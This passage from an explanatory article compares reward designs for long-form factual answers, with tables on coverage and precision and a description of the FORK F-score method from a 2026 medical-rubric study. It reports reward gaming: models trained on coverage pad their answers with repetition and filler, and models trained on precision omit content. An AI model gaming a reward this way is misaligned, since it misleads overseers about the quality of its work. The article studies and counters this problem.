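| Weights (coverage, accuracy on the list, truthfulness) | Coverage on LongWiki | Precision on LongWiki | Win rate on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 43.4% | 67.9% | 49.2% |
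| 0, 0, 1 | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |

Training for truthfulness alone raised precision by 29 points but cut coverage by the same amount. Giving coverage a quarter of the weight prevented that loss, and precision still rose by 12 points. Accuracy on the list could not replace coverage, because a model can score well on accuracy by addressing only the points it is sure of.

A developer who has a complete list can also use it without training the model. Santillana, whose Formula 1 benchmark has such a list, shows the model its contradicted claims and the facts it missed, asks it to revise its answer, and repeats this for a few rounds. The support precision of gpt-5.4-mini rose from 0.640 to 0.881. Unlike a reward, which is a single number, this feedback includes the facts the model left out. But it needs the same complete list, so it doesn't remove the main obstacle to rewarding coverage.

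### When paying for coverage produces padding

Many developers now train models on checklists, often called rubrics, for tasks that have no single correct answer, such as medical advice. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions, with coverage of the rubric as the only reward. The average length of its answers almost quadrupled. In one answer about allergies and coughing, the model repeatedly signed off with "Stay well!" and then gave more of the same advice.

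Unlike support precision, which favors saying less, the rubric favors saying more, because about 90% of its criteria require something to be present and extra text can only help meet those. Training raised the share of these criteria that the model met from 20.3% to 35.3%. For criteria that require leaving something out, the share fell from 40.4% to 37.2%.

Their remedy, called FORK, is an F-score with a stricter kind of precision:

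1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence.
2. It matches each criterion in the rubric to the units that help meet it. Each criterion has one credit, which those units share equally.
3. It sets a minimum number of credits. A unit that reaches the minimum counts as necessary.
4. It judges separately whether each unit is factually correct.
5. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, and the reward is the F-score of this precision and the coverage of the rubric.

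Sharing the credit discourages repetition. If three sentences all say that the Ohio plant closed, each gets only a third of the credit.

This precision also penalises filler, which ordinary support precision rewards. Adding ten trivially true sentences to answer B raised its F-score from 0.8 to 0.86 under the usual definition. If those sentences count as unnecessary, B's precision falls to 4 out of 15, or 0.27, and its F-score drops to 0.4. Answer C scores 0, because "challenges" meets no criterion. One drawback is that if the units are whole sentences instead of claims, one wrong word in B, which is a single sentence, reduces its precision, and therefore its reward, to zero.

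The table shows results on the medical test questions. GPT-5.4 graded the answers and compared them with those of the model before training. The paper doesn't give a unit for the lengths, but they are probably in characters.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
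| Coverage, with criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Coverage, with new criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

After training for coverage alone, the model's answers were preferred by GPT-5.4 to the original model's only 3.1% of the time. FORK raised this win rate to 68.0%. The abstract gives the improvement as 10.6% to 68.0%, but 10.6% is the win rate of the version that adds criteria during training. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, the win rate was 7.1% for coverage alone and 74.1% for FORK. The effect was smaller on science questions, where FORK with β at 1.25 raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5%.

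Adding "be necessary" and "be correct" to the rubric hardly helped. They were only two criteria among many in a weighted sum, so the model could miss both and still score well.

Ryu and colleagues also compared ways of combining the same two measures. With a simple average instead of the F-score, precision was slightly higher (55.3% against 53.2%), but coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%. They observed that high precision made up for low coverage during training, as one would expect from a weighted sum. Setting the F-score's β to 1.25 raised coverage to 35.8%, about the same as training for coverage alone, with 49.0% precision. Raising β to 2 lowered precision to 43.6% without increasing coverage further.

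Despite its high win rate, FORK scored slightly lower than the original model for factual correctness. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 gave FORK's answers 4.81, the original model's 4.90 and those produced by training on coverage alone 3.77. FORK's answers were more complete and safer than the original ones, and they avoided most of the damage from padding. No people compared the answers, but FORK also did well when GPT-5.4 used different instructions.

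The questions came without source documents, so the judge relied on its own knowledge to decide whether a unit was correct. For a grounded task, a developer could replace that step with a check against the source. Judging necessity would still be harder. On 40 sample answers, the training judge's ratings correlated with the majority view of three stronger models at 0.70 for correctness but only 0.53 for necessity. Sharing credits seems to help identify unnecessary units. When the researchers deleted the units that FORK rated unnecessary, coverage hardly changed until 40% of the text was gone, whereas it fell gradually when they asked a model directly which units to delete.
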